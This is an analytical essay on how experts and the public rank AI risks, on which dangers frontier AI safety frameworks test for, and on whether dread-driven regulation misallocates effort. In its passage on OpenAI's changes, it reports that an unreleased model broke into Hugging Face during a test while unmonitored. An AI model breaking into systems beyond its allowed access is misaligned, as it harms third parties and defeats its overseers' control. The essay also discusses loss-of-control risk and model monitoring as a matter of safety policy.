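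The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity. The last column assumes pragmatic efforts, and the others assume business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
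| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the cause is misuse, an AI system's own aims or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" is a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. "False information" means errors that AI spreads unintentionally; deliberate disinformation was a separate item.

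The order of these five risks means very little. Only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth, while pragmatic efforts lowered every risk's score by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The set of raters also varied by risk, so a gap of a few hundredths could come from who answered. Which risks are in the group is more informative. Two of the five, power centralization and false information, look nothing like the sudden mass killings that score high on dread risk.

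Lower in the ranking, the order depends more on the measure used. The panel gave AI systems pursuing goals in conflict with human ones about a 17% chance of catastrophe, and failures of governance about 14%. False information had a lower chance of catastrophe than either, but a higher mean severity, because panelists expected more harm from it at the middle levels. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) chose its five risks by their chance of catastrophe, and false information drops out of the top five on that measure.

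In all, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and all 24 still had at least a 5% chance with pragmatic efforts. The risks are not independent, and some overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating 18 risks as independent, each with a 10% chance, would therefore be wrong, though it would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined chance and warn readers against inferring that it is high.

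All 272 panelists were also asked to pick up to three risks that most concerned them, including risks outside their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but 20th on severity, perhaps because panelists see it every day.

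### What counted as a catastrophe

The panel counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, or did intangible damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. The 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks therefore covers much more than the mass death a reader will probably imagine.

The first two thresholds, a million deaths and $100 billion in damage, are equivalent only if a death is worth $100,000. At £2 million for each death prevented, a million deaths would come to £2 trillion, more than twenty times the financial threshold. The researchers raised that threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. One panelist, commenting on discrimination by AI, measured the cost in dollars per year. On that basis, losses of $20 billion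 a year would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks may therefore mostly reflect expensive cyberattacks, and readers can't tell from the published average how much of it reflects the chance of a million deaths.

Mean severity has the opposite problem, because it gives mass deaths too little weight. On the panel's scale, "substantial" harm (level 3) means 1 to 99 deaths, "severe" (level 4) means up to a million, and "catastrophic" (level 5) means more than a million. A risk that is certain to kill 1,000 people scores 4. A risk with a 75% chance of killing 50 people and a 25% chance of killing two million scores 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5, so it ranks lower, although its expected death toll is 500 times as high. Averaging the levels is like setting α well below 1 in the N^α formula.

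Weapons and dangerous capabilities reached the top group on a measure that scales down large disasters, so their position is harder to attribute to extra weight on mass deaths. But the wording of the two items may have raised their ratings. The full name of the weapons item ends with "and mass harm", and the description of dangerous capabilities mentions mass harm twice. Defining a risk as a source of mass harm partly answers the question of how severe it is, and panelists had no such prompt when they rated fraud or privacy.

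### What AI researchers in general worry about

A University College London survey, run in June and July 2024, reached a much larger and less specialized group. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers from 4,260 people who had recently written papers on AI, about 4% of those invited. Most respondents worked at universities or research organizations, and three quarters said their jobs mostly involved AI.

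Respondents wrote their own answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common category was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to a public debate that gives extreme dangers too much attention.

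The 3.4% is low partly because related concerns were counted separately: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together, the five categories come to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into two of them, which would put them ahead of malicious use. But nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so these researchers still worried more about what people do with AI than about what AI might do by itself. Americans did too when a Quinnipiac poll made them choose between the two.

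The researchers' answers also resembled the public's when they chose from a list. O'Donovan and colleagues asked them a question about AI's possible negative effects from a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups' top three choices were disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The lists first differed at the fourth item, where the public chose worse customer service and the researchers chose reduced social interaction. The public sample was British and the researchers came from around the world, but those based in Britain did not answer very differently from the rest.

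### The larger gap is over benefits

In the same comparison, 87% of AI researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. Over a third of the public, but under 1% of researchers, did not think AI would have a positive effect on people's lives.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts, using the 71 statements about AI's future from their German survey. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful, and they felt more positive about them. They also weighed risk and benefit differently. In the public's overall judgments, risk counted for half as much as benefit, and in the experts' judgments it counted for a third as much. (The public's ratio depends on the analysis. In the 2025 paper on the survey it was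 closer to three quarters.)

Participants rated the risk "for you personally", so experts might have given lower ratings because their own jobs and savings seemed safer. That is probably not the whole explanation, because in both groups the answers to a separate question about risk to society were so similar to the answers about personal risk that Brauner and colleagues dropped the societal question from the analysis.

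Two other comparisons, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, suggest that experts are not simply less worried. In a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues, 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share of the public (21%). More of the public was skeptical (25%, compared with 9.5% of the scientists). The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found them more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In September 2026, CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

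Liking a technology tends to lower a person's estimate of its risk, and AI experts like AI. Their low risk ratings could therefore be as biased as the public's high ones. Someone whose career depends on AI is unlikely to judge its dangers neutrally, even if they know far more about how it works.

### Who answered, and what they were asked

The group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. When it asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A year later, only 3.4% of answers in the London survey named existential risk as the main worry. These results are compatible, because a person can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation. That ranking doesn't match expected harm, since a 5% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 400 million expected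 deaths. Experts' worries, like the public's, seem to depend on something besides probability times harm.

A survey's questions also affect who answers it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. If other skeptics also declined, the AI Impacts figure of 5% is too high. Free-text questions avoid suggesting existential risk to respondents, but they measure what comes to mind first. In the London survey, 5% of researchers who thought human-level general AI was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

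Who chooses to take part in a survey can greatly affect the result. Kestin and Soares adapted the AI Impacts question for their Harvard audience, whose mean estimate before the talk was three times the researchers'. They attribute the difference mainly to who chose to attend, but also to changes in the wording and the progress of AI since 2023.

Professional background also affects how people rank the dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed people in national security between April and July 2026. IST's *AI and the future of national security* reports that 72% of them put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, and automated disinformation came second. People whose job is to watch adversaries naturally think of them, and asking about threats to US national security makes that answer more likely.

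In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies warned of another danger, that automating AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Unlike a survey, the statement doesn't give the number who refused to sign, and it can't show whether the signatories rank loss of control above bioweapons. But it is evidence that people inside the industry share this fear with outsiders.

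### Are experts free of dread?

The best evidence that experts judge risk without dread is the 1979 finding that their ratings tracked annual deaths. Those experts were judging hazards such as smoking and motor vehicles, for which death statistics existed. AI experts have no such statistics for an engineered pandemic or loss of control. Slovic warned in his 1987 paper that experts are prone to many of the same biases as lay people when they must go beyond the available data and rely on intuition.

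Saeri and colleagues report that Delphi panelists disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, including dangerous capabilities and power centralization. The panel therefore had little data and little agreement on two of its top five risks. A mean can hide such disagreement. If a fifth of raters gave a risk an 80% chance of catastrophe and the rest gave it 7%, the mean would be about 21.6%, almost exactly the published figure for dangerous capabilities, though hardly any rater would hold that view.

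Saeri and colleagues acknowledge research showing that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths rather than one million, so bias alone does not explain the gap between these estimates and the specialists'.

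People who already fear AI-assisted pandemics are also more likely to study them, and the Delphi panel included people who had nominated themselves. This self-selection would inflate the probabilities experts give, but it would change the *ranking* only if fear draws people into some fields more than others. That is plausible, because a researcher may study how to make AI systems more transparent out of curiosity, while most people who study AI takeover think it might happen.

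However, panelists did not simply choose risks in their own fields. About 60% claimed expertise in the lack of transparency of AI systems, more than for any other risk, yet it was not among the five most common concerns. Only 31% claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, the most common concern.

Experts are also susceptible to the availability heuristic. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the national security survey's lead author, said in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that several losses of control over advanced models had happened after the survey closed, and that she was sure they would have influenced the results. Some of that influence would be reasonable updating rather than bias. The Delphi panel finished its work in November 2025 and the London survey closed in July 2024, both before those incidents, so experts might well rank loss of control higher today.

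Nobody appears to have measured dread among AI experts directly. A researcher could ask a panel of experts to rate each risk on the psychometric scales and, separately, to estimate its probability, deaths and financial losses. If dread still predicted an expert's overall ranking after accounting for that expert's own estimates, it would be affecting the ranking. This test would not detect any dread that had already raised the estimates.

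Dread may therefore influence both groups, but the evidence does not show that it makes the public rank mass-casualty dangers higher than experts do. If anything, experts rank them higher. The Delphi panel's most common concern was weapons and cyberattacks, while Americans in the Seismic Foundation's test found messages about jobs more compelling than messages about weapons of mass destruction.

### What an expert ranking can be used for

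Planners can use the Delphi results to check whether their list of AI risks is missing anything important. Power centralization was the panel's second most common concern, and environmental harm kept a 12% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic efforts. Planners would need a reason to leave out both. They can also use the results to distinguish broad groups of risks, such as the top five from overreliance in 20th place, but not to separate risks ranked close together within a group.

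Experts can also supply provisional probabilities, provided planners ask them again about deaths and money separately. Their disagreements may be even more useful, because the purpose of assessment is to find things out. A good test might change the minds of experts who disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but no test of a model will settle how far AI will concentrate economic power.

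Planners should not treat the Delphi panel's ranking as the correct answer and score the public against it. Where the panel and the public disagree about AI, there is usually no record comparable to a table of annual deaths to check either against. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask how feasible or costly it would be to reduce each risk, so a high rank is not a recommendation to spend money on that risk. Knowing a lot about AI also does not qualify anyone to decide how many deaths are as bad as the collapse of a democracy.

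## Has public dread decided which AI dangers get tested?

Public dread probably didn't determine which dangers AI companies test for, at least not directly. The leading developers settled on most of their list in 2023 and 2024, before AI ranked high among public worries, and the list leaves out job losses, which worry people more. Yet the list is what we would expect if dread had shaped it, because it favors events that could kill or harm a great many people. Other explanations fit much the same list, so to tell them apart we need cases where their predictions differ.

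### What the lists contain

A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it looks for in its most advanced models and what it does when it finds one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates tracked categories, which the company measures for every major release, from research categories, where it is still working out what to measure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code must always assess four named risks.

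| Risk domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | None | Threshold | Named |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | None | Threshold | Named |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold | Not named separately |
| Loss of control | Research | Threshold | Threshold | Named |
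| Manipulation | Dropped | None | Threshold | Named |

Only biological and chemical weapons have full status in every column. "None" means the framework sets no threshold, not that the company ignores the danger. Anthropic, for example, deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects. The EU code also requires companies to look beyond the four named risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society among the areas they must consider.

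American state laws define the AI risks they cover partly by the size of the harm. Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and later amended it to be closer to California's law.

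California's threshold applies to a "single incident", which makes catastrophic potential part of the law. An AI system that killed 40 people in each of 100 separate accidents would cause 4,000 deaths without reaching the threshold. Bad medical advice that killed 200 people a year, one at a time, would not reach it either.

OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" is much higher, at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Both thresholds imply an exchange rate between lives and money. California's is $20 million a death, not far above the roughly $13 million that US transport officials use as the value of a statistical life. OpenAI's is vague, but 2,000 deaths and $200 billion would give $100 million a death. A danger that mainly kills people therefore qualifies more easily than one that mainly causes economic damage. The Delphi panel's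 definition of catastrophe implied only $100,000 a death, so economic damage qualified more easily.

### The reasons companies give

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". A danger is plausible if someone can trace a causal path from the model to the harm, and measurable if tests exist that closely track the potential for that harm. It is net new if nobody could have caused the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of 2021. It is instantaneous or irremediable if people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

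Severity resembles part of the psychologists' dread risk, and "net new" resembles part of their unknown risk. But OpenAI's rule excludes dangers that nobody can measure and slow ones that somebody could still repair, even though being unmeasurable or slow would tend to raise a hazard's unknown-risk score. The rule also leaves out whether people are frightened, whether they chose the risk and whether its harms are distributed fairly.

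Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covers events at least as bad as COVID-19. Google DeepMind chose the domains where its early research suggested that severe risks were "most likely to arise from future models", and said in a blog post that it aimed to address risks "in proportion to their severity". The EU code comes closest to using expected harm as its criterion. The Future of Life Institute's online edition of the relevant part, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes an instruction to settle doubts about the list of risks by considering the "probability and severity of harm". The code also applies the precautionary principle to risks where the data are too poor for a complete assessment.

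The reasons companies give for testing are weak evidence of their motives. A company that tested for bioweapons risk because it feared the headlines would still cite "severity" in its policy. Better evidence is what companies did when public dread and their own criteria favored testing different dangers.

### Where dread and the lists differ

Nuclear weapons were at the dreaded extreme of Slovic's map, so a list based on dread would keep them near the top. In April 2025 OpenAI downgraded nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to its research categories. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, fissile material is hard to obtain, and nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. OpenAI still builds safeguards against helping people make nuclear weapons. Anthropic's current thresholds also cover only chemical and biological weapons,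 although Anthropic (2023), a revised version of the original policy, covered radiological and nuclear weapons too.

By contrast, all three companies test for automated AI research, though it injures nobody by itself and seldom features in polls about AI. Anthropic does so because faster AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly, and because AI research is "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains".

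Persuasion is harder to interpret. The British public put disinformation among its top three concerns about AI, yet OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The company argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the revised framework's clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns.

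The law then led OpenAI to take up the subject again. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with the EU code and California's law. The framework includes "harmful manipulation" as one of four risk categories, but it describes the company's approach as exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A legal duty can evidently make a company list a danger without leading to much testing of it.

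### How much testing does each domain get?

Nobody appears to have published a count of staff, spending or tests by domain, and none of the three companies' frameworks includes one. The best substitute is how fully a company has worked out what to measure. OpenAI's governance framework describes three levels of risk for cyberattack and three for weapons, with examples of what a model can do at each. It also has three for loss of control, though OpenAI calls most of that scheme exploratory. It has none for manipulation. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from conceiving a weapon to releasing it, and it prioritizes them over chemical tests because biological weapons could do more harm. Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons.

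By this standard, biological weapons and cyberattack are well ahead. The standard measures maturity rather than assessment effort. Even a count of tests would be a misleading guide to effort, since one laboratory study with human volunteers can cost more than hundreds of automated tests.

OpenAI has introduced a related safeguard that checks a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company disclosed that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs.

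Two events had prompted the change. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had underestimated the model, so nobody was monitoring it. OpenAI also found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattack. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI moved a large amount of computing within weeks of the two events. Embarrassment may have contributed, but the company had also learned something about what its models could do.

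### How fear could reach the people who decide

Frightened voters could press legislators to require tests. Political scientists find that such pressure works best on issues the public ranks as important. On other issues, as Trippenbach and colleagues note, elites and institutions largely determine policy. AI was one of these lower-ranked issues when the current rules took shape. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter, and they worked for nine months with comments from companies, civil society and other specialists. In California, the governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose report informed SB 53.

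Public opinion may still have mattered, because most people favored regulating AI, which makes a safety law easier to pass. But that support would have helped a law about fraud or children just as much, so it does not explain why legislators wrote one about weapons and loss of control.

Companies also have reasons to care what the public fears. Fear of lawsuits does not explain well why they would test for catastrophes, because, as Wiener argued, a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $500 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of causing $5 trillion in damage, and also causes $1 billion a year in small harms. The catastrophe accounts for $5 billion a year in expected harm, five times as much as the small harms. But the company would lose at most $500 billion, so its expected liability for the catastrophe is only $0.5 billion a year,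 half what it could owe for the small harms, and liability alone would push it toward testing for those instead.

A company could also test for bioweapon risks to protect its reputation, because it anticipates public dread even if the public is calm today. Three Mile Island set back the entire nuclear power industry without clearly killing anyone, and AI executives may expect the first AI-assisted bioweapon to set back theirs. This explanation is plausible, but no published evidence confirms it or rules it out.

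The fears of insiders are better documented. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies published their first frameworks within a year. The Center for AI Safety organized the statement, and its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Late in 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder with long-standing programs on pandemics and AI risk, invited proposals for tests of what AI agents can do. If dread did shape the lists, it more likely came from a few hundred insiders than from the public. But we can't tell from a signature whether the signer was frightened, had made a careful estimate, or both.

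### Which came first?

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its own policy, which tracked cyberattack, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. In May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) listed autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The EU published its final code in July 2025. As late as June 2025, the Seismic Foundation's survey found AI low on the public's list of problems, and AI fears did not enter Chapman University's top ten until 2026.

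The rise in concern therefore came too late to have determined the original domains, and it has not visibly changed them since. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the latest has no threshold for jobs, children or relationships, the subjects that concern the public most. Google DeepMind has added manipulation since 2024, which is closer to a popular worry, but the EU code had named it as a risk in the meantime.

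The dates cannot rule out that older fears influenced which AI dangers get tested. People dreaded nuclear war and epidemics long before they heard of chatbots, and many Americans were already concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity.

### Severity, security, measurement and other regulators

Expert judgment of severity alone does not explain which dangers the frameworks cover. Of the five risks with the highest mean severity in the Delphi study, two have a clear place in the frameworks: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Competitive dynamics, power centralization and false information have no clear place in them.

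Anthropic's policy comes closest to including power centralization. Its threshold for automated research mentions "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", and it recommends controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing a model. In 2026 Anthropic separated what it promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if only the careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace of development. The policy therefore treats competition as a condition the company has to work under, not as something it can test for in a model.

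A lack of dread could explain these omissions, since a slow concentration of power involves no sudden mass death. Difficulty of measurement explains them equally well, because testing a model cannot show who will end up controlling it or how its developer's competitors will behave. Two companies gave less prominence to nuclear weapons, which people dread but which are hard to study outside government. All three included automated research, which few people dread but which is easier to study. Both cases favor the measurement explanation, but they are only two cases. Ease of measurement doesn't guarantee inclusion, though, since OpenAI dropped persuasion, which researchers can measure by experiment.

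National-security agencies were interested in these domains before AI companies were. The category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) comes from military and civil-defense planning. A company building a list from severity alone would have little reason to group chemical weapons with biological ones, which OpenAI considers potentially much worse. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's first policy, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test whether their models could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons or cyberattacks, and whether the models could copy themselves. The later frameworks closely match these commitments, but the companies helped shape them, so influence may have run both ways.

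Even under this explanation, past public dread may play some part. Governments agreed to ban the use of poison gas and germ weapons in 1925, after the First World War made gas notorious. If public horror helped create the agencies and treaties that deal with such weapons, it also partly shapes the priorities of a company that adopts the agencies' categories, whatever its own staff feel.

Existing regulation explains several of the gaps. Courts and regulators already deal with fraud, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and OpenAI's "net new" criterion excludes harms that people could cause as easily without advanced AI. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter likewise said it covers risks specific to the most advanced models. A domain's absence from a frontier framework therefore doesn't mean that society neglects it. Job losses are an exception, since no regulator is responsible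 for preventing them. The difficulty of measurement better explains that gap, because the number of jobs lost depends on what employers do with a model as well as on what it can do.

### When public fear did set an agency's priorities

Public fear clearly did influence official effort at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the mid-1980s its administrator, Lee Thomas, asked about 75 of the agency's managers and specialists to compare the problems it dealt with. Their report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), covered 31 problems. Separate groups compared the problems by their risk of cancer, other illness, ecological damage and damage to welfare, such as harm to crops and buildings. Good data were scarce, so the groups relied heavily on their own judgment.

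The specialists ranked indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, and workers' exposure to chemicals as joint first among cancer risks. Official estimates at the time attributed 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancer deaths a year to radon. Yet the EPA put little effort into radon, other indoor air pollution or global warming, and a great deal into hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks, which the specialists considered medium or low risks. The team also looked at opinion polls and found that the agency's effort matched public concern better than the specialists' estimates of risk.

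Here it is unusually easy to trace how public fear led to government action. Alarm over Love Canal led Congress to pass the Superfund law, and in 1986 Congress renewed the program with $8.5 billion over five years. The EPA had to spend that money on waste sites, whatever its own specialists thought of the risk. Congress had passed nothing comparable for the air inside homes.

Other explanations account for part of the mismatch. The groups ranked the risk that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already controlling it well. That probably does not explain the low ranking of the waste sites, since Superfund had finished cleaning up very few of them by 1987. The EPA also shared responsibility for workplace chemicals and consumer products with other agencies, which gave it a reason to do less about both. Spending can also shape opinion, because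 people may see a large federal cleanup program as a sign that there is something to fear.

The next administrator, William Reilly, asked the agency's independent Science Advisory Board to review the findings. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the board recommended that the EPA focus its effort where it had the best opportunities to reduce risk, and that it take ecological damage as seriously as damage to health. The board ranked habitat destruction and climate change among the highest ecological risks and oil spills among the lower ones, a year after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska. The board traced the mismatch to the nation's environmental laws, which it thought reflected public perceptions of risk more than scientific understanding.

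Nobody can yet make the same comparison for AI. The EPA had a public budget divided by program, while AI companies keep their assessment budgets private. No AI law pays for work in one domain, as Superfund does. The EU code requires companies to assess four risks in proportion to the danger, but the companies largely decide how much to spend on each. The visible evidence suggests that AI testing, unlike the EPA's spending, follows specialists' concerns, though only partly, and mostly omits the public's concerns about jobs and children.

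### How strong is the causal evidence?

The evidence that growing public fear of AI determined which domains get tested is very weak, and the timing is strong evidence against it. The evidence is better that the current lists came from specialists' judgments of severity, combined with what they could measure and what security agencies already worried about, but it is only moderately strong because it comes from a few published documents and a handful of revisions. It also doesn't show how much dread influenced the specialists' judgments or the security agencies' categories.

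Internal budgets and meeting records would be the best evidence of whether dread has decided which dangers companies test for. Without them, the best test would be a burst of publicity, such as from a popular film, about an AI danger that told companies nothing new about their models. If a company then moved staff to work on that danger, dread would be the most likely reason. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach cannot serve as this test because the breach was both alarming and informative.

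## When does following dread lead to worse priorities?

Following dread leads to worse priorities when people fear an outcome so much that they stop considering how likely it is, or when the effort they spend on it would have prevented more harm elsewhere. Psychologists have good experimental evidence that fear can make people neglect probability. The evidence that this causes deaths is more disputed, even for toxic waste and air travel, and nobody has measured the harm for AI.

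### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argued that strong emotion makes people neglect probability, and that governments then regulate unlikely dangers because voters demand it. His clearest evidence is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), who asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imagined study that might end in a $20 penalty or in a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The table gives the median answers.

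| Possible outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Someone who would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of one. The median participant offered about 70 times as much. For the cash penalty, the same calculation gives 18 cents, and the median offer was five to six times that.

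The payments were imaginary and each person judged only one of the chances, so nobody had to justify valuing the avoidance of a 1% chance nearly as much as the avoidance of a 99% chance. But bodily reactions follow a similar pattern. In other experiments, the stated intensity of a painful shock affected how aroused people became while waiting for it, but its probability did not.

Sunstein tested the idea on a realistic danger by asking 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times as high, the average amount rose by 173% if the cancer was described plainly and by 81% if it was described gruesomely. Sunstein had predicted a smaller rise with the gruesome description, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both increases also fell far short of the roughly tenfold rise that standard theory predicts,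 so the students were fairly insensitive to probability even without the gruesome details.

Part of the problem is that small probabilities mean little to most people. Kunreuther and colleagues, whom Sunstein cites, found that people would pay about the same to insure against a 1 in 100,000 risk as against a 1 in 10 million risk. Emotion also seems to affect how people judge risk. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to nuclear waste, which tends to cause outrage, and radon, which doesn't. People saw the waste as a much greater threat even when the two risks were identical, and outrage had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Some of that outrage may have been a moral objection to whoever left the waste there, rather than a mistake about probability.

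Probability neglect differs from the availability heuristic, which makes memorable dangers seem more likely than they are. An analyst can try to tell the two apart by correcting people's probability estimates. If their fear then falls, it came from the mistaken estimates, and if it doesn't, they probably weren't using the estimates.

Neglecting how small risks add up can also make people too calm. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that chance adds up to about 1%. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI harms that are rare in any one conversation. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in four million conversations will give it about 250 times in a billion conversations.

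### Does fear-driven regulation save fewer lives?

In a 1993 book, Stephen Breyer, who soon afterward joined the US Supreme Court, argued that public fear and bad regulation reinforce each other. Zubler's review, *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1994), describes how people overestimate a small risk and Congress responds with strict but inconsistent laws. Regulators then have to defend decisions that rest on uncertain science. The decisions look arbitrary, so people become more worried and press for still stricter rules.

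A waste dump in New Hampshire was already clean enough that a child could eat its dirt on 70 days a year without harm. Raising this to 245 days cost another $9.3 million, although the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer also compared what different rules cost per life saved, which was about $100,000 for a rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins and $4.2 billion for a rule on hazardous waste. In principle, the money spent to prevent one death under the waste rule could have prevented 42,000 under the cabin rule. But there are not 42,000 deaths in cabin fires to prevent, so a planner needs to know what the *next* million dollars would buy, which can't be worked out from an average cost.

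The sewage rules that Breyer described are a stronger example because they would cause more deaths than they prevented. They were meant to save one life every five years, but they encouraged cities to burn the waste, which would cause two extra cancer deaths a year, or ten for every life saved.

Later researchers tried to measure the effects of such choices. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 measures. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. In a second study, Tengs and John Graham calculated that the United States could save 60,200 more lives a year by moving money to the more cost-effective measures.

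That famous number is probably much too high. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the 90 environmental measures in the second study and found that the EPA had put only 11 of them into effect. Tengs said the study had treated just 20 of its 185 measures as unused. The study must therefore have counted the cost of at least 59 environmental measures that the agency never required, and this money could not be redirected because it was not being spent. Heinzerling also objected that the studies ignored every benefit of environmental rules except the number of lives saved. Less than 2% of the supposed gain came from moving money within the EPA, the agency whose priorities public fear had most plainly affected.

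Sunstein's own example has a similar weakness. An EPA ban on asbestos shingles would have cost $72 million to $106 million for each life saved, but these figures come from a court decision that struck down the ban, partly because of its cost. Breyer wanted a small group of politically insulated civil servants to make such comparisons across government, an idea Senator Joe Biden called "presumptuous and elitist". The asbestos case suggests that courts were already making some of these comparisons, though Heinzerling calls the decision controversial.

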